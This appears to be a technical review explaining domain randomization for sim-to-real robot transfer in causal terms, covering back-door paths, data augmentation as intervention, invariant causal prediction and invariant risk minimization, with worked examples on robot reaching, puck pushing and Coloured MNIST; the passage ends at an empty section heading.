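# Domain Randomization as Intervention on Nuisance Variables: What Causal Invariance Explains About Sim-to-Real Transfer

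## Domain randomization and the causal terms needed to analyse it

Domain randomization is a way of training a robot in simulation so that what it learns carries over to a physical one. During training, the simulator randomly varies settings such as the colour of the table, the position of the lamp, the weight of an object, and the delay between a command and the resulting movement. Training produces a policy, a program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Engineers then run the policy on the real robot, often with no further training.

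Domain randomization exists because real robot data is slow and expensive to collect, and a half-trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings. Simulated data is fast and cheap, but simulators are wrong in places. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, traces the errors to physical effects that the simulator omits, badly estimated parameters, and the solver's discrete time steps. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy may learn motor commands too weak to move the real arm at all. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) points out that simulators also tend to simplify everyday details such as changes in light, noise and sensor delays, which adds to the mismatch.

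Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap, and they use the phrase in two senses. Liu and David mean the mismatch between the simulator's predictions and real observations. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, mean the performance that a policy π loses because of the mismatch:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

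Here $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the expected total reward of π in the real world, and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is that of the best possible policy there. Domain randomization aims to reduce the loss in performance without making the simulator more accurate, which is why its success needs explaining.

Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomization to work from 1995 that added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. Current methods mostly randomize the simulator's parameters instead.

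### The procedure

Designers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine before randomizing anything. For example, Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy that maps images and a written instruction to motor commands, for a two-armed mobile robot in kitchens. They first recorded the real robot following test motions and searched for simulator parameters that reproduced the recordings. This cut the average error in the gripper's position on held-out motions from 83.4 mm to 13.3 mm. Their claim that the policy trained without real-world data therefore applies to its training on robot tasks, not to the calibration. The model also started from a pre-trained vision-language network.

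The next step is to choose which parameters to randomize. Some make no difference to a task (the mass of an idealized rolling ball), while others are decisive (the length of a pendulum that the robot must balance). Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a small set, because the computation needed to estimate an average over simulators grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Researchers often randomize many more. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) randomized 95 parameters to teach an arm to push a puck across a table.

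The designer sets a range for each factor, mostly by judgement. Peng and colleagues let the mass of each arm segment vary between a quarter and four times its default, and the mass of the puck between 0.1 and 0.4 kg; the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 robot-manipulation paper, reports choosing ranges to cover plausible variations broadly, without extensive tuning. Too little randomness achieves nothing, and too much prevents the policy from learning the task.

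During training the simulator draws a value for every factor, usually once at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), and holds it until the episode ends. Muratore and colleagues note that this convention has no rigorous theoretical justification, though it has practical ones. If the simulator redrew the sizes of stacked cubes at every time step, for example, the cubes would separate or overlap, and the stack would appear to move by itself. Other factors can feasibly be redrawn during an episode, and *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares draws made once per episode with draws made at every simulation step. Peng and colleagues used both methods, keeping masses fixed for an episode while changing sensor noise and the delay between actions at each step. The timing matters to the argument about why randomization works, because a policy can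 in principle use the first moments of an episode to infer a value that stays fixed, but not one that changes unpredictably from frame to frame.

Training then minimizes the average loss over all these draws:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\ell(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights of the policy's neural network, ξ for the full list of simulator settings, and p(ξ) for the distribution that the designer chose. The inner term ℓ(θ, ξ) is the loss that the policy incurs in a simulator with settings ξ. For a network that predicts something from an image, such as an object's position, that is its prediction error. In reinforcement learning, where the policy learns by trial and error from rewards, it is the negative of the expected return:

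$$\ell(\theta, \xi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{\xi}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The reward at step t depends on the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. To use this objective, an existing learning algorithm only has to draw a new ξ at the start of each episode, as *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) points out.

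The formula contains no term for the real world, so any guarantee about the real robot requires a further assumption linking p(ξ) to reality. Because the objective is an average, a policy can also score well on it while doing badly in settings that the simulator rarely samples.

The puck experiment gives a clean comparison at the last step, deployment. Peng and colleagues trained the same kind of memoryless network with and without randomized dynamics. On the real arm, the network trained in the fixed simulator succeeded in none of 10 trials, while the one trained in randomized simulators succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. The samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for a difference that large.

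### Visual and dynamics randomization

Visual randomization changes the camera's images. Baik and Lee scaled the brightness of their lights by a random factor between roughly 0.35 and 2.8, varied the lights' colour temperature from a warm 2,700 kelvin to a cold 9,000, tilted the camera by up to five degrees and gave objects random colours. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, credit visual randomization to a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues.

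Dynamics randomization changes how things move. The puck experiment, for example, randomized mass, friction, damping, motor gains and delay. Its policy used no images because it received the puck's position directly from a tracking system.

Many recent systems randomize both visuals and dynamics. Baik and Lee also drew object masses between 0.1 and 0.5 kg and varied the friction of objects, door handles and the robot itself. They acknowledge that they did not isolate the contribution of individual factors, so their robot's performance does not show which kind of randomization mattered. The two kinds are not interchangeable, because training on many table textures does not teach a policy to control an arm with stiff joints. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise concludes that visual randomization alone cannot resolve a mismatch in dynamics.

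A deeper difference is that changing the table's colour does not change the correct movement, whereas making an object heavier may. Describing this difference precisely requires terms from reinforcement learning and the study of causation.

### A robot arm and a mug

In a simple example, a robot arm is fixed to a table below a camera and has to reach a mug somewhere on the table.

Reinforcement learning describes such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. In the example, the state contains the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the position of the mug. An action is a command to the joints, the transition rule is the physics, and the arm receives the reward when its gripper gets close enough to the mug. "Markov" means that, given the action,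 what happens next depends only on the present state.

The policy receives an image rather than the state itself. The renderer (or, in reality, the camera) produces this image from the state through a map q. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) studies families of environments that have the same states and physics and differ only in q. It assumes that each image could have come from only one state. In the example, a still image does not show how fast the joints are moving, so the assumption holds only if the policy also gets the joint velocities from the arm's own sensors. The mug must also be in full view, so the assumption fails when the arm blocks the camera.

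Now suppose that the designer assembled the training scenes from two kinds of room. Kitchens have pale tables, and the mug stands on the left in 90% of them. Workshops have grey tables, and the mug stands on the left in only 10%. Half of the scenes are kitchens. A structural causal model writes this down as a set of equations, each of which gives one variable in terms of its direct causes and some random noise U:

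$$C := U_C \qquad T := f_T(C) \qquad M := f_M(C, U_M)$$

$$X := q(M, T, J) \qquad A := g(M, J)$$

C is the kind of room, T the table's colour, M the position of the mug, J the position of the joints, X the image and A the correct action. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side. The kind of room determines the table's colour, but repainting the table does not change the kind of room.

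In the equations, the table's colour does not influence the correct action, but the two are correlated because the kind of room, C, influences both. C is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. It is an unobserved confounder because the policy does not receive C as an input.

Confounding is what makes observing differ from intervening. Someone who looks through the training images and picks out those with a pale table finds the mug on the left in 90% of them. In symbols, P(left | T = pale) = 0.9. Someone who goes into every scene and paints the table pale, whatever the room, finds the mug on the left in half of them:

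$$P(\text{left} \mid do(T = \text{pale})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The operator do(T = pale) denotes an intervention that replaces the equation for T with "T := pale" and leaves every other equation unchanged. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use scurvy to explain the difference between observing and intervening. The health of sailors who happen to eat fruit is a different quantity from the health of the crew if everyone had to eat fruit. They call an intervention hard when it fixes a variable at a constant, and soft when it changes the variable's distribution and may keep some of its old dependencies.

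In this example, the colour of the table is a nuisance variable because it changes the observation but not the correct action. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021) write an image as o(x, e), where x is the relevant properties of the scene and e is the irrelevant ones. What counts as irrelevant depends on the task. For example, mug colour is relevant if the instruction is to reach for the red mug rather than the blue one.

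The table's colour is also a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the target (here, the correct action) in training through a relation that may not hold at deployment. Not every nuisance variable is spurious. If the lamp's brightness were unrelated to the mug's position, it would make the images more varied but would not predict the correct action. The mug's position is a causal feature because its relation to the correct action stays the same whatever colour the table is.

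Ordinary training cannot tell these features apart. The kitchens and the workshops can be treated as two training environments, each with its own distribution of images. Pooled training, or empirical risk minimization, combines the data and minimizes the average loss. A policy that reaches left when the table is pale and right otherwise is using a shortcut, which picks the correct side in nine scenes out of ten. When the mug is visible, a policy that locates it will do better, and enough training may produce one. When the arm hides the mug, the table's colour is real evidence of the mug's position in the training data, so even a perfect learner would use it.

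Basic domain randomization is also pooled training, with each draw of ξ serving as a training environment. The alternative is to add an invariance objective, a loss that penalizes the model for behaving differently across environments. The best-known example is invariant risk minimization, which looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

One more term says when two versions of a task are the same task. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group G of equivalent states,

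$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid s_1, a) = P(G \mid s_2, a)$$

The definition is deliberately circular. Two states are equivalent when they give the same reward and lead with the same probabilities to equivalent states. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot, for which new kitchen wallpaper is irrelevant. They extend the term from states to whole MDPs, calling two MDPs bisimilar if they match after the equivalent states within each are merged.

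The two kinds of randomization differ in whether the simulators they produce are bisimilar. In the arm example, simulators that differ only in the colour of the table are bisimilar, but a simulator with loose joints and one with stiff joints are not, because the same command moves the arm to different places. Zhang and colleagues analyse the first kind, holding the physics fixed and letting the images vary. Chen and colleagues analyse the second. They let the policy see the state directly and vary the physics, so each episode takes place in one of a set of different MDPs and the policy doesn't know which.

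Suppose a policy trained with both kinds of randomization successfully reaches a real mug on a table different from every table in the simulator. The policy may have learned to ignore tables, or some of the training tables may have been similar enough to this one. It may also have detected in the first half-second that this arm moves sluggishly, and corrected for it. Success alone therefore doesn't show whether a randomized policy transfers because it ignores the nuisances, because it has seen similar conditions in training, or because it infers which conditions it is in.

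## The intervention account: randomizing a nuisance breaks its link with the target

According to the intervention account, a randomized policy transfers because it has learned to ignore the nuisances. If the simulator picks the table's colour at random, the colour no longer predicts where the mug is, and the policy gains nothing by using it. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) developed the argument for image classifiers in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. Mozifian and colleagues extended it to simulators and reinforcement learning.

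### Closing the back door

Ilse and colleagues begin with a classifier that tells cows from camels. In its training photos, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier can therefore do well by using the ground as a cue, but may then fail on a camel in a pasture.

Their causal graph has six variables. A hidden confounder c, such as the country where someone took the photo, influences both the domain d (the landscape) and the label y (the animal). The domain causes one group of features, $h_d$, such as the colours of the ground. The label causes another group, $h_y$, such as the animal's shape. The two groups together produce the image x:

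$$c \rightarrow d \rightarrow h_d \rightarrow x \qquad\qquad c \rightarrow y \rightarrow h_y \rightarrow x$$

The landscape does not cause the animal, but the path d ← c → y connects them. It is called a back-door path because it enters d through an incoming arrow. The path makes $h_d$ predictive of the label, so pooled training rewards a classifier for using $h_d$ as well as $h_y$.

Intervening on the domain would remove the path and leave p(y | do(d)) = p(y), but it would require moving a cow to the desert. The other option is to intervene on $h_d$, for example by bringing sand to the pasture. Ilse and colleagues use a noise intervention, do($h_d$ = ξ), which sets $h_d$ to random values ξ and so cuts the arrow from d to $h_d$. The country still influences both the landscape and the animal, but the landscape no longer affects the image.

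The effect on pooled training follows in one line. After the intervention, $h_d$ is independent of y and $h_y$ taken together, so

$$p(y \mid h_d, h_y) = \frac{p(y, h_y)\,p(h_d)}{p(h_y)\,p(h_d)} = p(y \mid h_y)$$

The best predictor ignores $h_d$ even without an invariance objective. This assumes that the image shows $h_y$ clearly enough to separate it from $h_d$, and that training gets close to the best predictor.

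Ilse and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with ten features, five from the domain and five from the label. When they added strong random noise to all five domain features during training, a linear regression did as well on test data as one trained only on the label's features. With noise on just three of the five, the regression still did better than one trained without noise, even when some of the label's features got noise too.

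In the mug example, c is the kind of room, d is its furnishings and $h_d$ is the table's colour. The mug's position takes the place of the label, and $h_y$ is how the mug appears in the image.

### A background that agrees with the target in 90% of episodes

Suppose a target is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the policy has two clues to its side. The background matches the target's side in 90% of training episodes. The policy's direct reading of the target's position is correct 80% of the time, because clutter partly hides the target. The errors in the two clues are independent.

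| Background | Position reading | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| correct | wrong | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| wrong | correct | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The clues disagree in 26% of episodes, and the background is correct in most of these (18% of all episodes). The best pooled predictor therefore always follows the background and scores 90%. If the robot moves to a building where the background agrees with the side only 10% of the time, the same predictor scores 10%, far worse than guessing.

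If the simulator instead chooses the background by a coin toss in every episode, the background carries no information about the side, so the best predictor follows the position reading. It is 80% accurate in training and 80% accurate at deployment, whether the background agrees with the side 90% of the time or 10%.

The randomized policy isn't the best one in either building. If the deployment building had matched the original training scenes, it would have scored ten points lower than a policy that used the background. In the building where the relationship is reversed, a policy designed for the reversal could do the opposite of what the background indicates and score 90%. The advantage of the randomized policy is that its score doesn't depend on the agreement rate, which nobody knows beforehand.

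The simulator doesn't have to randomize every episode. If it randomizes a share λ of them, the background agrees with the side in 0.9 − 0.4λ of all episodes. Once λ exceeds a quarter, this falls below 80% and the position reading becomes the better clue. However, this works only if the policy cannot distinguish the randomized episodes from the rest. If the random backgrounds are garish patterns and the originals look like photographs, the policy can learn to rely on any background that looks ordinary, as many in the new building will.

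Ilse and colleagues ran a very similar test with a real network on a coloured version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had to classify digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the experimenters had flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape gave the right answer only 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A network trained on the two pooled domains scored 87.4% on them and 17.1% on the test domain. With random changes of hue and small shifts of position, the scores were 72.1% and 74.1%, close to the 75% ceiling for a network that uses shape alone.

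### When an edited image can stand in for an intervention

Ilse and colleagues work with photos that already exist, so they cannot repaint the scene and have to edit the image. They call their condition for a suitable edit intervention-augmentation equivariance:

$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d, h_y)\big) = f\big(do(h_d), h_y\big)$$

Here f is the process that turns features into an image. The left side describes taking a picture and then editing it, while the right side describes changing the scene and then taking the picture. The condition holds if, for every edit, some change to $h_d$ produces the same image. The features $h_y$ are the same on both sides, so the edit must not change them.

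A hue shift rotates every colour in the image by the same angle around the colour wheel. The condition holds for the coloured digits, because the result looks exactly as if someone had written the digit in different ink. It fails in an example from Mozifian and colleagues, where a robot must reach a red goal, because the shifted image no longer matches the reward. It can also fail in bird classification, where a different colour may mean a different species, as Wang and Veitch (2022) point out in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*.

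A hue shift can also meet the condition and still leave the shortcut in place. Grey has no hue to rotate, so the workshop tables in the mug example stay grey and the policy can keep using them. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, therefore overstates the effect of augmentation by describing it as an intervention on an image's style that breaks any spurious association between style and label.

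A slightly off-centre crop resembles the view from a camera pointed in a slightly different direction, although a real camera movement would also change the perspective. For naming an animal, the framing belongs to $h_d$, and the condition holds approximately as long as the animal stays in the picture. For reaching a mug, whether the condition holds depends on how the policy locates the mug. The crop moves the mug, the table and the arm together, so a policy that judges the mug's position relative to the arm is unaffected, but one that relies on pixel coordinates gets conflicting evidence. A mirror flip is worse, because a mug on the right now appears on the left while the recorded correct action still goes right.

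The edit must also be strong enough to erase the old value. Turning an image by an angle drawn from the full circle makes its final orientation independent of its original one, but turning it by a few degrees does not. Ilse and colleagues measured this on digits from three domains, each with its own orientation, by training a second network to predict a digit's domain. The network's accuracy was 93% with random rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and 52% with rotations over the full circle, compared with about 33% for chance.

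Applying too many edits can also reduce accuracy. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten of their augmentations at once instead of a selected few, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.5% on rotated digits and from 74.9% to 58.8% on a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They suspect that some combinations destroyed $h_y$. Random rotation was harmful on the second set even by itself, probably because animals are normally upright and a network can use that to recognize them. Rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so checking that an edit preserves the label is not enough to show that the edit is harmless.

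Wang and Veitch prove a stricter result. Pooled training on augmented images yields the best predictor that is unaffected by the nuisance if three conditions hold:

- Each edit is equivalent to changing only the nuisance.
- The edits between them produce every value that the nuisance can take.
- The nuisance is "purely spurious": given the nuisance and the part of the image that it doesn't affect, the rest of the image carries no further information about the label.

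Shadows violate the third condition. A mug's shadow depends on both the lamp and the mug's position, so when the arm hides the mug, the shadow helps show where it is. A policy trained under random lamps can still use shadows and may then struggle in diffuse light. Wang and Veitch show that an invariance objective can replace the third condition if it forces the network to represent the original and edited images identically. They regard augmentation that meets the conditions as the gold standard but doubt that anyone can achieve it in practice. Hand-picked edits often miss some values of the nuisance variable, and deep networks sometimes memorize the edits they have seen and fail on new ones.

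Augmentation is usually said to prevent overfitting by supplying more examples. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) isolates its causal benefit by assuming unlimited data, where overfitting cannot occur. In the paper's linear model, a hidden confounder influences both the input and the outcome, which biases ordinary regression. The paper shows that an edit which leaves the true outcome function unchanged produces the same data as a soft intervention on the input, and that it reduces the bias when it acts along the spurious features. This is good support for the intervention account, because the improvement cannot come from a larger sample. However, the designer must have some idea of where the spurious features are. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) similarly warns that some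 augmentations fail to block the back-door path.

### Interventions inside a simulator

With a simulator, designers don't need to imitate an intervention, because they can carry out do(T) themselves. Rabinovitz and colleagues write the resulting training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DR}} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x, e}\big[\,l(o(x, e), y)\,\big]$$

where o(x, e) is, as before, the image of a scene with relevant properties x and irrelevant properties e, and y is the label. The simulator draws e without regard to x, so the two are independent by construction. If y doesn't depend on e either, minimizing this loss encourages predictions that ignore e.

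Deng and colleagues describe both domain randomization and augmentation as ways of simulating interventions. This is true relative to the real world, since neither method changes a physical scene. Within the simulated world, however, randomization is a real intervention, and it has practical advantages over editing an image. The simulator can change the table's color without changing the red goal's, and when it moves the lamp, the shadows move too.

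Mozifian and colleagues name the two kinds of change by where they occur. A rendering intervention changes the map q from the state to the image, for example by giving the table a new texture or moving the camera. A post-rendering intervention changes the finished image, for example by cropping, flipping or rotating it. Post-rendering interventions apply more widely because they don't require access to the simulator, but the designer has to check that they don't contradict the reward. Some methods fall in between, such as pasting natural video into the background with image processing.

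### Theorem 1: intervening on every variable

Mozifian and colleagues support their account with two theorems. Theorem 1 applies when the state consists of variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the reward is a linear function of them with Gaussian noise. If training includes an intervention on each variable, the data contain enough information to identify the direct causes of the reward.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem from causal inference. The idea is that the relation between the reward and its true causes stays the same when someone changes any other variable, while a variable that merely correlates with the reward loses that correlation when someone sets it from outside.

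Mozifian and colleagues conclude from this that randomization need not be realistic. A texture that no real table has will work, because the texture only needs to vary across training environments.

The theorem is a weak basis for that conclusion. It requires an intervention on every variable, but the simulator in the experiments varied only the background colour and the table's colour and texture. The arm and the target looked the same throughout, so the theorem would not apply even if all its other assumptions held. Those assumptions are also far from the robot's situation, because the theorem concerns a short list of variables with linear effects, and the policy had to learn from pixels.

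Also, identifiability means only that some method could find the causes from the data, for example by comparing the environments with one another. Pooled training makes no such comparison, so we need a further argument to show that it will find them too.

Finally, the direct causes of the reward are not enough for control. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The reward at any moment depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires the velocities. Their theorem therefore uses all the ancestors of the reward, meaning its direct causes, the causes of those, and so on.

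### Theorem 2: leaving the task unchanged

Under Theorem 2, every intervention that results in a bisimilar MDP, one with the same rewards and equivalent futures, is valid. Mozifian and colleagues define a valid intervention as one that "positively affects generalization performance." Taken literally, the theorem means that any change to the surroundings that leaves the task unchanged will improve generalization.

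The proof doesn't establish that. Its first step is the principle from causal inference that an intervention is valid unless it acts on the target variable. In that field, "valid" means that data from the intervention won't mislead a search for causes, though the data may still be useless. The second step uses the theorem by Zhang and colleagues to connect the ancestors of the reward with bisimilarity. Together the two steps show at most that the task is unchanged.

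An intervention can produce a bisimilar MDP without improving generalization. Suppose the simulator repaints the wall behind the camera. The new MDP is bisimilar to the old one, but no image changes, so generalization can't improve. Or suppose the simulator makes the background agree with the target's side in every episode. This MDP is also bisimilar, because the rewards and physics haven't changed. But the best predictor now follows the background, scoring 100% in training and only 10% in the building where the background agrees 10% of the time. An intervention can weaken a shortcut only if it changes what the policy sees and makes the nuisance less dependent on the target. Mozifian and colleagues seem to recognize part of this in their introduction, where they warn that perturbing irrelevant factors can make real-world performance worse.

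A weaker version of Theorem 2 is true and useful. If an intervention produces an MDP bisimilar to the original, and the image still shows the state, then the correct action in each state stays the same. A designer can therefore repaint tables without worrying that the policy will learn the wrong movements. This reasoning does not cover a heavier puck or a stiffer joint, so Theorem 2 does not explain why dynamics randomization succeeded in the puck experiment.

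### Randomization without a confounder

Ilse and colleagues apply their graph to one of the best-known cases of domain randomization, Tobin and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which a network learned from simulated images to locate objects on a table. Ilse and colleagues argue that a hidden confounder makes the lighting, for example, correlate with the objects' locations, and that randomization breaks this correlation.

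This confounder has no obvious source. For each training image, the simulator randomized the positions of the objects, the number and positions of the lights, the textures of the table, floor and robot, and the camera's placement. Tobin and colleagues describe nothing that would tie the lights to the objects. A simulator with one fixed lamp and no randomization would not have had the correlation either, because lighting that never changes cannot correlate with anything.

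Randomization can still help in such a case, but for a different reason. Suppose the wall is blue in every training episode. A policy that always reaches for the target gets the same training score as one that reaches for the target when the wall is blue and otherwise goes left, so training gives no reason to prefer the first. Once the simulator varies the wall's colour, the second policy starts to fail and scores lower. The trained policy learns to ignore the colour because training now includes cases in which the two policies behave differently. The simulator has intervened on the wall, but there was no spurious correlation to break.

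The back-door argument fits better when the training scenes contain a real correlation, as they might if a designer copied them from actual kitchens and workshops. Even then, the argument determines the best predictor only for the wall colours that the simulator produces. Two policies can act identically on all of those colours and still act differently on a colour unlike any of them.

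## What invariance theory proves about learning from interventions

Pooled training mixes the data from every simulator setting. Another line of research keeps each environment's data separate and compares the environments to find relations that hold in all of them. Most of the mathematics in the intervention account comes from this research. Each theorem requires a particular kind of variation in the training data, which a randomized simulator might not provide.

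### Searching for predictors that work everywhere

If a regression uses all the direct causes of a target Y and nothing else, intervening on any variable other than Y leaves the regression unchanged. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this fact to develop a method for finding causes. The method needs data from at least two environments, labeled by environment, but it doesn't require information about what differed between them.

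The central assumption is that some set of predictors S* satisfies the same equation in every environment e:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e \gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients γ* are zero for every variable outside S*. The noise ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in S*. The direct causes (parents) of Y meet this assumption if the relations are linear, no hidden variable confounds Y with its causes, and nobody intervenes on Y.

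For every subset of the predictors, the method regresses Y on those variables and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in all environments. It then outputs the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

A small example shows why it is necessary to take only the variables common to all the subsets. Suppose a robot pushes a puck across a chalky table. $X_1$ is the strength of the push, Y is the distance the puck slides, and $X_2$ is the length of the streak it leaves in the chalk. Measured from their averages and in suitable units, Y equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals Y plus more noise. Each noise term has a variance of 1. The pushes have a variance of 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second.

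| Predictors | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | rejected |
| push | 1.0 × push, error variance 1 | the same | accepted |
| streak | 0.67 × streak | 0.83 × streak | rejected |
| push and streak | 0.5 × push + 0.5 × streak, error variance 0.5 | the same | accepted |

Two subsets pass, and the one with the smaller error includes the streak, which doesn't cause anything. That subset passes only because neither environment interfered with the streaks. The push is the only variable in both subsets, so the method correctly returns the push alone.

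The same reasoning works in general. The true set S* passes unless the test makes a mistake, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α, often 5%. Whenever S* passes, a variable outside S* cannot be in every accepted subset. Writing Ŝ for the output, Peters and colleagues therefore obtain

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee limits false discoveries, but the method can still miss true causes. With a single environment, for instance, the empty subset passes the invariance test, so the method returns no causes.

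Pooled regression on the same puck data predicts with 0.5 × push + 0.5 × streak, because this halves the mean squared error compared with using the push alone. Suppose someone then wipes the table and draws random streaks with the same spread as those in the first environment. The pooled predictor's error rises from 0.5 to 2, while the error of a predictor that uses only the push stays at 1. The training data contained enough information to identify the push as the cause, but pooled regression also used the streak, which is an effect.

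### Which variables the interventions must change

Mozifian and colleagues' Theorem 1 rests on a result by Peters and colleagues about when the method finds all the parents of Y. For linear relations with Gaussian noise, it is enough to intervene separately on each variable other than Y, or to have one ordinary environment and a second that randomly rescales or shifts the noise of all those variables simultaneously.

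The second option looks a lot like domain randomization. A designer could collect one dataset from the default simulator and another with everything perturbed at once, instead of varying the factors one by one. However, "every variable" includes the causes of the target, which visual randomization does not perturb.

This omission makes the method fail. Suppose the environments differ only in textures and lighting, and all place the mug the same way. The target then has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty subset passes the test and the output is empty, however many textures the simulator has used. Peters and colleagues similarly note that intervening on effects of the target only rules them out as parents. Intervening on a cause can be much more informative. In some causal graphs, intervening on one well-chosen parent is enough to identify all the parents.

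A designer who randomizes a table's colour in simulation has already decided that the colour is irrelevant, and the simulator puts that decision into the data. Visual randomization therefore doesn't identify which features are causal, but the policy can still benefit from the designer's decision if it is right.

Invariant causal prediction is also impractical for images. It runs one regression for each subset of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables require about a million regressions. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything that matters to the task.

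### Invariant risk minimization

To deal with pixels, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over subsets with a representation that a network learns. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and a predictor w turns the features into an answer. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

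The first part minimizes loss, as pooled training does. The constraint requires w to be the best predictor for these features in each environment separately. For common losses, this means that the average value of Y for a given value of the features is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

This requirement is weaker than invariant causal prediction's, which also needs the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example like the puck's in which the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction would reject even the true cause, because predictions from it have larger errors in the second environment. Their constraint accepts the true cause and rejects the regression that adds the effect, because the best weight on the effect is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in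 the second.

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimization for each environment. The practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here Φ produces the prediction directly, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient shows whether making the predictions slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, the predictor isn't optimal there, and the objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

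Coloured MNIST, the digit task from the previous section, comes from this paper. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. A predictor that uses only colour with 85% confidence is well calibrated on average, but it is overconfident in the first environment, where the gradient is about +0.087, and underconfident in the second, where the gradient is about −0.087. These gradients cancel in the pooled loss, so pooled training does not change the confidence. The penalty squares each gradient before adding them, so they no longer cancel. A predictor that uses only shape with 75% confidence has zero penalty because its confidence matches its accuracy in both environments.

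The network trained with invariant risk minimization scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where pooled training scored 17.1%. A network given only greyscale digits scored 73.0% in the test environment. Ilse and colleagues reached 74.1% there by randomizing hue and position, but they had to choose edits suited to the nuisance, whereas invariant risk minimization only required knowing which environment each image came from.

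Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear case. They assume that Y depends linearly on some hidden causal variables, and that the input is a linear mixture of these and other, possibly spurious, variables from which the causal ones can be recovered. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r (roughly, keeps r independent features), then a predictor that is invariant across more than

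$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training environments is invariant across all environments. With 100 dimensions and rank 10, this means more than 100 environments. With rank 50, it means more than 52. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough in the Coloured MNIST experiment, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical penalty on variants of that task.

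A simulator can easily produce hundreds of environments. The harder requirement is that they differ in how well the spurious feature predicts the target. If every environment chooses the table's colour by a coin toss, pooled training already does not reward using the colour, so the penalty does not help. The penalty could help with a correlation that the designer failed to remove, if that correlation is stronger in some environments than in others.

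Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that pooled training can find an invariant predictor by itself when a single predictor makes no errors in any environment, though they warn that this may take data from many environments. Reaching for a fully visible mug is close to this case, because the image determines the correct action whatever the table looks like. When the arm hides the mug, no predictor is perfect, and using the table's colour can again reduce the average loss.

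### Why control needs the ancestors of the reward

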